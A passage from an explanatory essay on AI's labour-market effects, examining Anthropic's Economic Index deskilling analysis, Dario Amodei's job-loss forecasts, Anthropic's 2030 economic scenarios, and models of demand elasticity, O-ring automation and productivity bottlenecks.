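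Anthropic acknowledged that the education a task requires may be a poor measure of the expertise it requires. Its example was an electrician connecting wires to circuit breakers, a task that its own model rates as needing little education and that Autor and Thompson would rate as expert. They measure expertise by vocabulary, so a task scores high if its description uses words that are rare in ordinary English and that, when they occur, come predictably from one field, such as plumbing or engineering. Expertise measured this way predicts higher pay even among occupations with similar education levels. The two measures are likely to disagree most on tasks learned on the job, which are also the tasks that Claude is least likely to cover.

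Averages are another difficulty. In the theory, the hardest remaining task decides who can enter an occupation, but Anthropic reported the average for all the remaining tasks. If Claude takes over nine of a technical writer's ten most demanding tasks, the average drops a long way, but newcomers must still be able to do the tenth. (Autor and Thompson use averages too when they turn to the data, so Anthropic is in good company.)

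I count the number of tasks as a more serious omission.

Autor and Thompson found that occupations that lose tasks tend to shrink, whatever expertise those tasks require, because there is less work to do. This effect can outweigh the growth in employment from easier entry. In Anthropic's exercise, technical writers lose demanding tasks, which should make the job easier to enter and bring in new workers, but having fewer tasks should also reduce the need for technical writers. Anthropic's prediction of rising employment accounts only for easier entry.

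The theory also applies only when the machine does the task without an expert. If a travel agent must check Claude's itineraries for impossible connections, the job still requires someone who can plan an itinerary, and the barrier to entry stays roughly the same. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, extended the theory to tasks that people still perform but find easier with AI, as when a nurse practitioner uses it to make part of a diagnosis that once required a doctor. They found that occupations with nearly identical exposure to AI differed substantially in how many new workers would qualify. In their model, the best-paid experts gain the most because few other people are close enough to qualify for their jobs. Their estimates rely on language models' ratings of each task, which they admit are hard to validate.

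A single result for each occupation can also hide opposite effects within it. Autor and Thompson expect AI to raise pay for senior software engineers and lower it for entry-level ones. Senior engineers gain by handing over routine code, which is a chore for them, but writing that code is the main thing junior engineers have to offer. Anthropic's exercise uses the same list of tasks for both groups.

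Early evidence on AI supports parts of the theory. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey compared hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries before and after the release of ChatGPT. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), their research found that postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI. It also found that wages rose where AI could take over the routine parts of a job and fell where it could take over the specialised parts. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the same research more cautiously, saying that advertised wages rose in the first case but did not rise in the second, which is weaker support for the prediction that deskilling cuts pay.

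*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found that US wages fell by 4.9% in highly exposed occupations relative to barely exposed ones, with no detectable change in employment. This looks more like lost expertise than mass replacement, but employment didn't rise either, and the researchers didn't separate expert tasks from inexpert ones. They also found that exposed workers were moving to new jobs less often, which gives employers more power over pay and could explain the wage decline without any change in who qualifies for the work.

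### Removing a task on paper

All of Anthropic's deskilling results assume that workers stop doing a task once it appears in Claude use, but nothing in the data shows that any workers have stopped. Anthropic wrote in its summary that it was "not necessarily predicting" deskilling, since the labour market could adjust in ways the analysis doesn't account for, and called the results a signal of the most immediate effects.

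Jobs also tend to change when tasks leave them. Few firms would employ a technical writer only to draw sketches and watch experiments, so an employer would either redesign the job or abolish it. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the US economic policy group EIG, warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing out the exposed tasks, because the remaining tasks may expand and new ones may appear. In the Minneapolis Fed's *How much of your job will AI take over*, the economist Lukas Mann says he writes much less code than he used to and spends much more time checking it. Anthropic's method would remove the coding from his job without counting the additional checking.

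Effective coverage has a related weakness, because it adds tasks together as if they were independent. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that this assumption is almost certainly wrong for most real jobs, where automating one task changes how productive a worker is at the others. If checking the clerk's database entries takes as long as typing them did, a score of 60% overstates how much of the week Claude has freed. The remaining tasks may also become more valuable if they become bottlenecks.

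Anthropic wrote that AI probably replaces work that data entry clerks used to do by hand, but that when a conversation matches a teacher's task of giving a lecture, it is much harder to say that any teacher lectured less.

The teacher example applies to a large part of the data, since education was the second-largest category on Claude.ai in November, at 15% of conversations. Anthropic attributed most of it to help with coursework and preparing teaching materials. A student who asks Claude to explain photosynthesis adds to the coverage of a teacher's job. The deskilling exercise then treats the task as removed from that job, even though the teacher still has to explain photosynthesis to the class. The student may have had no one else to ask, in which case Claude provided extra teaching without replacing anyone's work.

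Even for data entry clerks, "likely" is a judgement about the kind of work, not something Anthropic observed. Evidence of substitution would have to come from employers, such as a firm that now sends its forms to Claude and has stopped hiring people to type them. Anthropic suggested that its API records could help in future by showing which tasks businesses have built into their regular operations.

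## Dario Amodei's case that AI will replace workers

Amodei's case is about what happens once models can do most office work, so it doesn't depend on the January report being wrong. In an essay he published the same month, he agreed that AI was "likely not" displacing jobs yet. The core of his case has changed little since May 2025, although Fortune described him as softening it in May 2026 and hardening it again in June.

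### His statements from May 2025 to June 2026

In the best-known version of his case, an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He imagined a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". According to the article, he and others expect employers to stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and then give existing jobs to AI agents, which are programs that carry out work with little supervision. If they are right about the order, the first losses will be jobs that are never opened, which are harder to see than layoffs.

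In November 2025 Amodei repeated the warning on *60 Minutes*. Rude Vulture's *AI Could Eliminate Half of Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs* quotes an unnamed interview, probably this one, in which he says that models are "already quite good at" much of what entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial professionals do.

Amodei made his case most fully in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs but left the unemployment range out of his discussion of labour. Axios had written that AI could "wipe out" the jobs, whereas Amodei writes in one part of the essay that AI could "displace" them and in another that it will "disrupt" them. A disrupted job may still exist, with different tasks and perhaps lower pay, so it isn't entirely clear what would have to happen by 2030 for him to have been right.

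In May 2026 Amodei appeared beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, and said that when AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands until it fills their time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported in Fortune that Amodei was "changing the narrative". But he had changed the emphasis, and perhaps the tone, more than the argument. In his January essay he had made the same argument, with the same percentages, to describe a stage that farming passed through before machines took over nearly all of it. He also warned at the May event that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption".

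A month later he returned to lasting job loss in another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Westfield's *Anthropic's Amodei Advocates for AI-Related Job Displacement Plan* (2026) quotes him saying there is a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite efforts to limit the harm, because such loss might be an "intrinsic property" of a technology that broadly replicates human thinking. Business Today's *We should do everything we can to prevent it* (2026) quotes his view that society should try to "minimise or prevent it". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that he proposed a universal basic income if demand for labour falls permanently, paid for by taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax.

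Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that month, prioritized expanding unemployment insurance in a scenario with 10% unemployment. For unprecedented unemployment, the company suggested replacing the income of a large share of the workforce, but admitted that it was "less certain about the right answers".

### Why he expects AI to differ from earlier machines

Amodei starts with the history of farming, which he thinks shows how labour markets normally cope with new technology. Better ploughs first made farmers more productive at parts of their work. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over some parts completely, and farmers did more of what was left, so their output and wages kept rising. Eventually machines did almost all the work and farm employment collapsed, but people moved to factories and later to offices. He accepts that AI could follow the same course but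 says he would "bet pretty strongly against it", for four reasons.

Amodei first points to the speed of AI progress. In about two years, he writes, models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or nearly all of the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. He argues that workers can't retrain that quickly. He says speed alone makes the transition more painful but doesn't prevent an eventual recovery.

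His argument that job losses will last rests mostly on his second reason, the breadth of AI's abilities. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so junior staff could move to the other two fields if a machine disrupted only one, but AI could disrupt all three at once. Unlike a threshing machine, it could also do the new jobs that would normally appear as old ones vanish. This is what he means by calling AI "a general labor substitute for humans".

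The third is that AI seems to be advancing from lower to higher ability within each kind of work. Amodei says that Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong at coding, and that other white-collar work is beginning to follow. Someone whose skill becomes obsolete can learn another, but people whom AI outperforms at nearly everything have no obvious work to move into. He fears they could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

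This is the least convincing of the four. People use Claude for tasks that require more schooling than the average task in the economy, which suggests that AI will first affect graduates starting professional careers. One wouldn't expect to find them in an underclass defined by low ability. This doesn't refute Amodei, because he compares weaker and stronger workers within a field.

His last reason is that AI developers can fix their models' weaknesses. A widget machine may still need people to load the raw material. Even if loading takes only 1% of the old effort per widget, workers can keep their jobs by loading enough for 100 times as many widgets. AI developers, however, measure what each model does badly, collect examples and train the next model on them. Image models once drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, which many people took for a permanent limitation, but developers soon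 corrected it. On this view, the 10% of a job that AI can't yet do protects the worker only until a later model can do it.

### Replies and counter-replies

Critics often accuse forecasts of this kind of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistake of supposing that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. The Daily Economy's *Are the Benefits of AI Worth the Risk of ‘White-Collar Bloodbath’?* compares AI's critics with the Luddites, who wrecked textile machinery in the early nineteenth century, and cites the economist Paul Krugman's explanation of the fallacy. The charge does not apply to Amodei, who writes that there is no fixed lump of labour. He expects plenty of new work but doubts that employers will need people to do it.

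OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made the historical version of the objection, writing that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. Dimon made it at the May event, saying that capitalist society is "very good at recreating jobs", though not always in the town that lost its factory. Past recoveries are a good reason to be slow to predict permanent unemployment, but they don't settle the matter, because Amodei claims that earlier machines replaced only a small part of what people can do. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how capable AI will become, which is hard to predict from economic history.

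Peter McCrory, whose July 2026 essay reported no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far, has replied that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged", according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said AI is strong at some tasks and weak at neighbouring ones, so people must still direct the work and catch mistakes. Six months earlier, Amodei had written in a footnote that models were improving fairly evenly along every dimension and that an uneven profile might not matter in the end.

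Both men work from much the same evidence, and Amodei is probably right about many individual weaknesses. But his examples are defects in a model, which more training can fix. A better model wouldn't remove a hospital's requirement that a doctor sign every diagnosis. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, describes two limits of this kind. People may prefer that a person do certain work, and they may insist on human judgement where a decision has moral weight.

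Amodei is less sure of his case when it comes to work that relies on a human touch. He notes that companies already use AI widely in customer service, and that his sister, during a difficult pregnancy, found Claude's bedside manner better than her doctors'. He accepts that some tasks need a human touch but doubts there are enough of them to employ nearly everyone. He also doesn't expect physical work to protect workers for long, because machines already do much of it and powerful AI could speed up the development of robots.

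Slow adoption is another possible obstacle. Anton Korinek, who heads Anthropic's economic studies of transformative AI, said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it," it will have no economic impact. Amodei says he has already allowed for this. He thinks AI more capable than any person could arrive in one or two years, but that the job losses could take up to five because some companies will take years to adopt it. If established firms are too slow, he expects start-ups with far fewer employees to take their business.

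The most technical reply to Amodei's case relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by trading even if one is better at everything. Amodei answers that this logic "starts to break down" if AI is thousands of times more productive than humans. He argues that small transaction costs could then outweigh the gains from trade, and that human wages could be very low.

An invented example shows the problem with wages. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 1,000 contracts or write up 100 medical visits, while a person can do one of either. The AI gives up ten contracts for every write-up and the person gives up only one, so the person should specialise in write-ups. But the AI can do a write-up in 36 seconds, so if an hour of AI time costs $10, nobody will pay the person more than ten cents for an hour's work.

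If computing power were so scarce that the same hour of AI time cost $10,000, the person could earn up to $100. Comparative advantage guarantees that some work is worth a person's time, but whether anyone could live on the pay depends largely on the price of computing. Amodei's answer is weaker than it looks because he doesn't consider scarce computing power.

Workers could also do badly while keeping their jobs. *Why I’m worried about job loss*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies to the writer David Oks, who had called the panic about AI and jobs overblown. The post accepts that Oks may be right about comparative advantage and bottlenecks, but argues that the labour market could still get worse for workers through pressure on wages, the loss of junior jobs where people learn a profession, and a larger share of income going to the owners of capital.

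### Whether the January report contradicted him

The January articles contrasted Amodei's forecast with the finding that 52% of Claude.ai conversations involved augmentation. The same contrast appeared in the May 2025 Axios interview where he made the forecast. Axios wrote that, according to Anthropic's research, people were using AI mainly for augmentation. Amodei expected this to change, saying that companies' use would tip toward automation in "as little as a couple of years or less".

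The dates don't show a contradiction either. One to five years from the interview means between May 2026 and May 2030. Anthropic took its sample in November 2025, six months before that period begins. The sample also predates Claude Opus 4.5 and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. It therefore doesn't refute a prediction about later years. Axios came close to saying so in January, when it concluded that the job apocalypse "is not here yet".

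The report could still have undermined one of Amodei's reasons for the forecast. For instance, if success rates on the same tasks had not improved from one generation of models to the next, his claim that developers quickly fill the gaps would have looked much weaker. But Anthropic measured success for the first time in that report, so it had no earlier figures to compare.

Some later data have already counted against Amodei's forecast. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so the fastest version of the forecast, unemployment of 10% or more within a year, was wrong. At a steady pace over five years, about 16% of entry-level white-collar jobs would have disappeared by December 2026, 19 months into the period. Each year without large losses means the remaining losses must come faster, which makes the forecast less likely but does not disprove it.

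Amodei has never said how he expects job losses to be spread over the forecast period, so most interim evidence can't count against the forecast. If employers wait until agents are reliable and then all adopt them at once, he should expect little job loss in 2026. The end date is also slightly uncertain, because in January 2026 he again wrote "1–5 years" without saying whether he was still counting from May 2025. Counting from January 2026 would extend the window to January 2031.

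### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Anthropic's economists published a model in which Amodei's forecast is one possible outcome among several. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out what different assumptions about AI would mean for US jobs and wages by the start of 2030. McCrory is one of its five authors. The paper attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios and describes them as illustrations, not predictions.

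The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks. Each task consists of many instances, such as individual contract reviews, and AI can help a worker with an instance or do it outright. In the model, AI affects only the 62% of workers in cognitive occupations, which include managers, professionals, and sales and office staff. The rest, such as builders and drivers, do work that AI can't affect.

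When AI automates cognitive tasks, employers need fewer cognitive workers. Wages for these workers fall too slowly to prevent layoffs. Meanwhile, employers elsewhere in the economy need more workers, because output is growing and AI can't do those workers' tasks. Unemployment rises because laid-off workers take time to move into these other jobs. It rises more when wages adjust more slowly and when changing jobs is harder.

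| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of all work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per four automated | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value of searching outside one's group, relative to searching within it | 17% | 8% | 4% |
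| **Results** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

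Only the extreme scenario reaches the 10–20% unemployment that Amodei predicted, and only near the bottom of that range. Its growth rate of 15.4% a year also fits his picture of a booming economy with mass unemployment. Total labour income in that scenario is about what it would have been without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

The model's extreme assumptions resemble Amodei's reasons quite closely. Rapid progress and adoption correspond to his point about speed, and the 90% automation share corresponds to his view that AI will fill its remaining gaps. The absence of new human tasks matches his claim that AI will do the new jobs as well. The model treats all workers within a group as identical, so it has no counterpart to his point about the ability ladder and can't be used to test his forecast about entry-level jobs.

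How capable AI becomes isn't enough to produce the extreme result. The amount of work that people lose in the model is approximately

work lost = share of work done with AI × share automated × (1 − new tasks per automated task)

In the modest scenario, AI takes away 4% × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1%, of all the work people did before AI. In the extreme scenario, it takes away 30% × 0.9 × 1, or 27%. AI is used for 7.5 times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but it takes away 27 times as much.

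The paper's exact formula, which also counts the labour firms save when AI speeds up a worker, gives an eventual fall of about 23% in cognitive jobs under the extreme assumptions. The fall is about 9% if AI remains just as capable and widely used but the automation share and rate of new tasks come from the modest scenario. It is between 7% and 8% if AI's capability and use come from the substantial scenario, while the automation share and lack of new tasks come from the extreme one. Losses on Amodei's scale need both very capable AI and employers who use it almost entirely to replace people, with no new work for those people to do.

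The Economic Index supplies part of the evidence for the automation share. Korinek and colleagues note that about half of Claude.ai use and three quarters of API use looks like automation, which matches their modest and substantial scenarios. The press took the first figure as reassurance about jobs, while Korinek and colleagues use it in a model of job loss. Neither use of the figure is entirely reliable, because an "automated" conversation doesn't always mean that work has moved from a person to a machine in the way the model assumes.

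The unemployment results depend heavily on how quickly wages adjust. The main scenarios assume that within a year, cognitive wages close half the gap to the level that would employ everyone. If wages adjust much more slowly, overall unemployment in the extreme scenario rises to 15.2%, and cognitive wages end up 2.8% higher than without AI. If they adjust at once, unemployment is only 3.1%, but cognitive wages are 42% lower. In that last case, Amodei's unemployment forecast would be wrong even though cognitive workers had lost much of their pay, so unemployment alone is a poor test of whether he was right to worry.

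None of the published runs comes near 20% unemployment across the whole economy, the top of Amodei's range, and arithmetic suggests why that figure is hard to reach. Suppose one in five cognitive jobs is entry-level. Half of those would be about 6% of all jobs, so if nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise from about 4% to 10%. For the loss of half of entry-level cognitive jobs to raise unemployment to 20% on its own, more than half of all cognitive jobs would have to be entry-level. Reaching 20% therefore requires heavy losses among experienced workers too, or a recession that spreads from the first layoffs to the rest of the economy.

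The model excludes such a recession. It also excludes advanced robots, which is why builders and drivers do so well in it. If Amodei is right that physical work will be safe only briefly, the 34% wage gain outside cognitive work may not last. The division into two groups is also rough. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide for general readers, gives nursing as an example of a less exposed job that a programmer might move to, but the technical paper's cognitive group includes registered nurses.

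Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults and ran their answers through the model. The typical answers gave results close to the substantial scenario, with 4.6% unemployment. Respondents expect AI to be able to do more by 2030 than that scenario assumes, but they expect only about half of AI use to be automation.

The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. The economists wrote that the muted effects so far could mean that AI's impact will stay modest, or that the economy is at the very beginning of something extreme, and that "none of the three can be ruled out". Korinek nevertheless told Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that he expects the next year or two to show how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity are growing. For now, these are better to watch than unemployment because they change first in the model.

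Some outside economists who read a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. According to Anthropic, some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all and thought they might grow.

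## Whether help from AI preserves jobs

The reassuring articles of January 2026 took people's collaboration with Claude as evidence that those people keep their jobs. A literature review, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), cites some support for this. In research from 2025, demand for labour rose in occupations prone to augmentation and fell in those prone to automation, though the review adds that other researchers doubt AI caused such declines. But that research compared occupations, whereas the 52% figure is a share of conversations, and a collaborative conversation can lead to more hiring or less.

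### From a conversation to the demand for labour

A writer at a firm that produces articles for trade magazines might ask Claude for a draft, object to the opening and rework the piece with it over six turns. The Index counts this conversation as augmented because it is task iteration. Suppose drafting used to take her a day and now takes a morning. Whether she keeps her job depends on what else it involves, such as interviews and fact-checking, and on what her employer does with the time she saves. The total demand for writers depends on how many articles customers buy at the new price.

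The Index covers only the conversation and the task.

Even a productive collaboration can be temporary. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model production as a series of steps. A person can do a step alone or with AI's help, or AI can do several steps in a row, called a chain. Firms bundle steps into tasks and jobs, weighing the benefits of specialisation against coordination costs. In this model, a firm may give AI a step that a person does better because AI already does the steps on either side. The writer could work well with Claude on headlines for a year and then lose that step, even if Claude had become no better at it.

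### Ten writers and the same conversations

Suppose a trade employs ten writers, and all of them double their output per hour through augmented conversations. Their pay is the only cost of an article, their hourly wage doesn't change, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, so the price of an article halves. What happens next depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If A is the productivity multiple (here 2) and e is the elasticity, then

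writers needed = 10 × A^(e − 1)

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derived the condition behind this formula from a model of the textile industry. In the model, the price equals the wage divided by productivity, so when productivity rises by a factor of A, the price falls by the same factor. Customers then buy A^e times as much, but each unit takes only 1/A as much labour. Employment is therefore multiplied by A^e / A, and grows only if e is greater than 1.

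| Price elasticity (e) | Articles sold, compared with before | Writers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | about 7 |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | about 14 |

The conversations are the same in every row, and Claude would label all of them augmented. But three of the ten writers lose their jobs if the elasticity is 0.5, and employers hire four more if it is 1.5.

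The gap between the two outcomes grows as AI improves. If output per hour quadruples, the trade employs five writers at the lower elasticity and 20 at the higher one. But most experiments in real workplaces found smaller productivity gains, of 15–30%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). With a 20% gain, the ten writers become about nine or about eleven, a change that would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in the trade's employment.

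Some of the assumptions favor the optimistic case. If writers' pay makes up only half the price of an article and AI doesn't reduce the other costs, doubling output per hour lowers the price by just a quarter. At an elasticity of 1.5, the trade then employs fewer than eight writers, not 14, and employment grows only if the elasticity exceeds about 2.4. If employers keep the saving as profit, the price doesn't fall and five writers can meet the existing demand. However, AI may make the articles better or faster to produce, which could attract customers without a price cut.

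The example also describes a whole trade. A single firm that adopts AI before its rivals may hire writers even when overall demand is inelastic, because it can take the rivals' customers. The job losses then happen at those rivals.

### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that using coal more efficiently had increased total coal consumption. A better steam engine needed less coal for the same work, which made steam power cheap enough for many new uses. Here e is greater than 1, with coal in place of writers' hours. Optimists about AI apply the same logic to labour. Amodei did so in part in May 2026, when he said that the last 10% of a job expands to fill the worker's time.

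Whether the paradox holds for a product can change over time. Bessen's estimates, which he calls very rough, show that demand for three products went from highly elastic to almost completely inelastic.

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per hour in US cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. By the late twentieth century, people had nearly all the cloth they wanted, and lower prices increased sales only slightly. Production jobs in cotton and synthetic weaving fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of the loss. Bessen argues that when a product's price is high, many needs are unmet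 and a price cut brings in many new buyers, but when the price is low, most needs are already met.

For AI, this makes unmet demand a better guide to an occupation's future than how its members use Claude. Legal jobs may hold up, because many people go without legal advice they can't afford, and Bessen notes that the number of paralegals grew as software for searching legal documents boomed. Jobs writing trade-magazine articles look less secure, since readers have only so much time. These are guesses, because economists haven't measured how demand responds to price for most work. "We don't have data on consumer demand elasticities," Imas told the Dwarkesh Podcast.

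The comparison with coal also fails when AI can do the work without people. Jevons's steam engines burned coal, so more steam power meant more coal, but a publisher whose AI can write without help may sell many more articles and employ no writers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore limits the paradox to occupations where demand responds strongly to price and technology cannot easily replace the human skill.

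A simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) shows how much the latter condition matters. In it, AI fills whole positions instead of helping the people in them. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, where the trade in the example hires four more writers, unemployment in the simulation rises by 7.2 percentage points. At elasticities of 4 and 8, it rises by less than one point, because firms grow enough to take on AI and keep their human workers. AI does about a third of the work in every case.

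At the elasticity of 1.5, about 13 of the 22 jobs lost in the simulation are lost to reduced hiring and the rest to layoffs. Most of the losses are therefore jobs that employers never fill, the kind of loss Amodei expects to come first.

### How automating some tasks can help the worker

The "automation" label is an equally poor guide to job loss. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) show in *O-Ring Automation* that a worker can become more valuable when a machine takes over part of the job completely. Their model builds on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The theory describes work in which every task has to go well, so the value of the result is calculated by multiplying the quality levels of the tasks rather than adding them.

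Suppose the magazine writer divides a 40-hour week equally between research, interviews, drafting and checking. Let the quality of each task be 1 when she spends ten hours on it, and let quality rise in proportion to time. The value of her work is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Her employer then gives the research and drafting to an AI that does them as well as she did. She now spends 20 hours each on interviews and checking, so their quality doubles, and the value of the work rises to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If the AI were only half as good as she was at both tasks, the value would be the same as before, 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1.

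More generally, let a job have n tasks, of which AI does k at quality θ. The worker has h hours and produces quality a per hour. The value of the work is then

- before automation: (ah/n)^n
- after automation: θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

Gans and Goldfarb call the benefit of spending more time on fewer tasks the "focus" mechanism. If the writer gave Claude the research and drafting in single requests, Claude would label those conversations automated. Yet she would be worth more to her employer, and her pay might well rise. Gans and Goldfarb argue that this is why measures that simply add up exposed tasks overstate job losses.

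The gain in the example is probably too large. A second ten hours of fact-checking would find fewer errors than the first ten, so doubling the time wouldn't double the quality. Pay can also rise while jobs are lost, as happened to the accounting clerks Autor and Thompson studied. Gans himself writes in his essay for EIG that if 90% of lawyers' work were automated, they might serve more clients or there might be fewer of them.

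### When AI can do every task

The focus mechanism works only if the worker still has at least one task to focus on. Suppose AI takes over the interviews too, and the writer spends all 40 hours on checking. The quality of the checking is now 4, and so is the value of the work. If AI then learns to check at quality 1, the employer can produce articles worth 1 without a writer, or articles worth 4 with one. Her job depends on whether customers will pay enough extra for the better articles. Once AI can check at quality 4, the employer gains nothing by employing her, and more demand for articles no longer creates demand for writers.

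Employers also have the strongest reason to automate a job's last remaining task. Imas and a co-author give the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. If 19 other tasks in the job still need a person, the employer has to keep paying the worker after automating it, but if it is the only task left, the employer saves the worker's entire wage. The two therefore worry more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who score much higher on the usual measures of exposure to AI but combine seven or eight different tasks.

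A job could therefore improve for years and then disappear quickly. A reader commenting on the essay warned white-collar workers that they would become more and more valuable, "until suddenly, you're not". Gans is less definite about pay in the final stage. The worker's remaining contribution may be more valuable than ever, but the employer has a better alternative to fall back on, so wages could go up or down.

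Few occupations have been completely automated so far. Of the 271 occupations listed in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But he wrote in 2019, when he could still say that AI failed "miserably" at many things people do. He also limited his argument to the next ten or twenty years, because AI might replace whole occupations after that.

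Bottlenecks may not last either. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where machines improve by learning from data, an economy whose tasks depend strongly on one another always ends up fully automated. This result holds only in the long run, and the model does not predict when it would happen. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, suggests why the early effects of automation could be a poor guide to later ones. People often do one task partly because it makes them better at another. For example, a writer who drafts her own articles becomes a better judge of other people's. When the first few tasks in such a group are automated, workers keep doing some of them for practice, so output changes little, but automating the rest has a larger effect.

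According to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), the number of human jobs can collapse near full automation while average pay in the surviving jobs holds up or even rises. Good pay among the remaining workers therefore wouldn't be evidence that jobs are safe.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Writers who lose their jobs at a magazine may find work elsewhere, so total demand for labour also depends on the rest of the economy. Gans's essay summarises the framework economists most often use to analyse this, which comes from a 2019 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The framework separates three effects of automation.

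The displacement effect is the work that people lose when machines take over their tasks. If AI writes all the routine product announcements, the magazine needs fewer hours from its writers. The productivity effect adds work, because cheaper production raises demand for the tasks people still do. The magazine may publish more articles that need interviews, and its customers may spend what they save on restaurant meals, which creates work for cooks. The new-task effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement, is work that didn't exist before, such as checking AI-written articles for invented sources.

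The gains may not match the losses or go to the same people. The productivity effect is weakest when AI is only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces. The writer still loses the work, but the price of an article barely falls, so customers have little extra to spend. For a given set of automated tasks, mediocre AI can therefore be worse for workers than very good AI.

New tasks are the hardest of the three to predict. Korinek and colleagues assumed a number for them in each of their 2030 scenarios.

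The seven-writer case involves no displacement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense, because people still take part in every task. Employment falls only because output per writer rises by more than customer demand. Three writers would lose their jobs even if augmentation meant that machines had taken over no tasks.

### How bottlenecks change the productivity estimates

Anthropic's January report estimates how much AI could add to the growth of US labour productivity (output per hour worked), but it does not forecast employment. Anthropic took the time Claude saves on each task, weighted it by the task's share of wages, added up the results, and assumed the total gain would arrive over ten years. This gave 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year for both Claude.ai and the API.

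Anthropic then reduced the savings to account for Claude's failures and, separately, changed its assumption about how the tasks within a job fit together. That assumption is expressed as the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It differs from the price elasticity in the writers example, which concerns customers. When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, tasks are complements, and those that AI doesn't speed up limit the gains from those it does. For instance, a teacher who prepares lessons faster still has to spend the same time in class. Workers can shift toward the tasks where AI helps most when the elasticity is above 1.

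Suppose AI makes half of the magazine writer's work ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. Under Anthropic's formula, her output per hour rises to 3.2 times its previous level if the elasticity of substitution is 1, but only to 1.8 times if it is 0.5. At 0.5, her output could never more than double, even if AI did its half instantly.

| Assumptions | Extra productivity growth, percentage points a year |
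|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution 1, no discount for failures | 1.8 |
| Elasticity of substitution 1, discounted for failures | 1.2 (Claude.ai), 1.0 (API) |
| Elasticity of substitution 0.5, no discount for failures | 0.7–0.9 |
| Elasticity of substitution 0.5, discounted for failures | 0.8 (Claude.ai), 0.6 (API) |
| Elasticity of substitution 1.5, no discount for failures | 2.2–2.6 |

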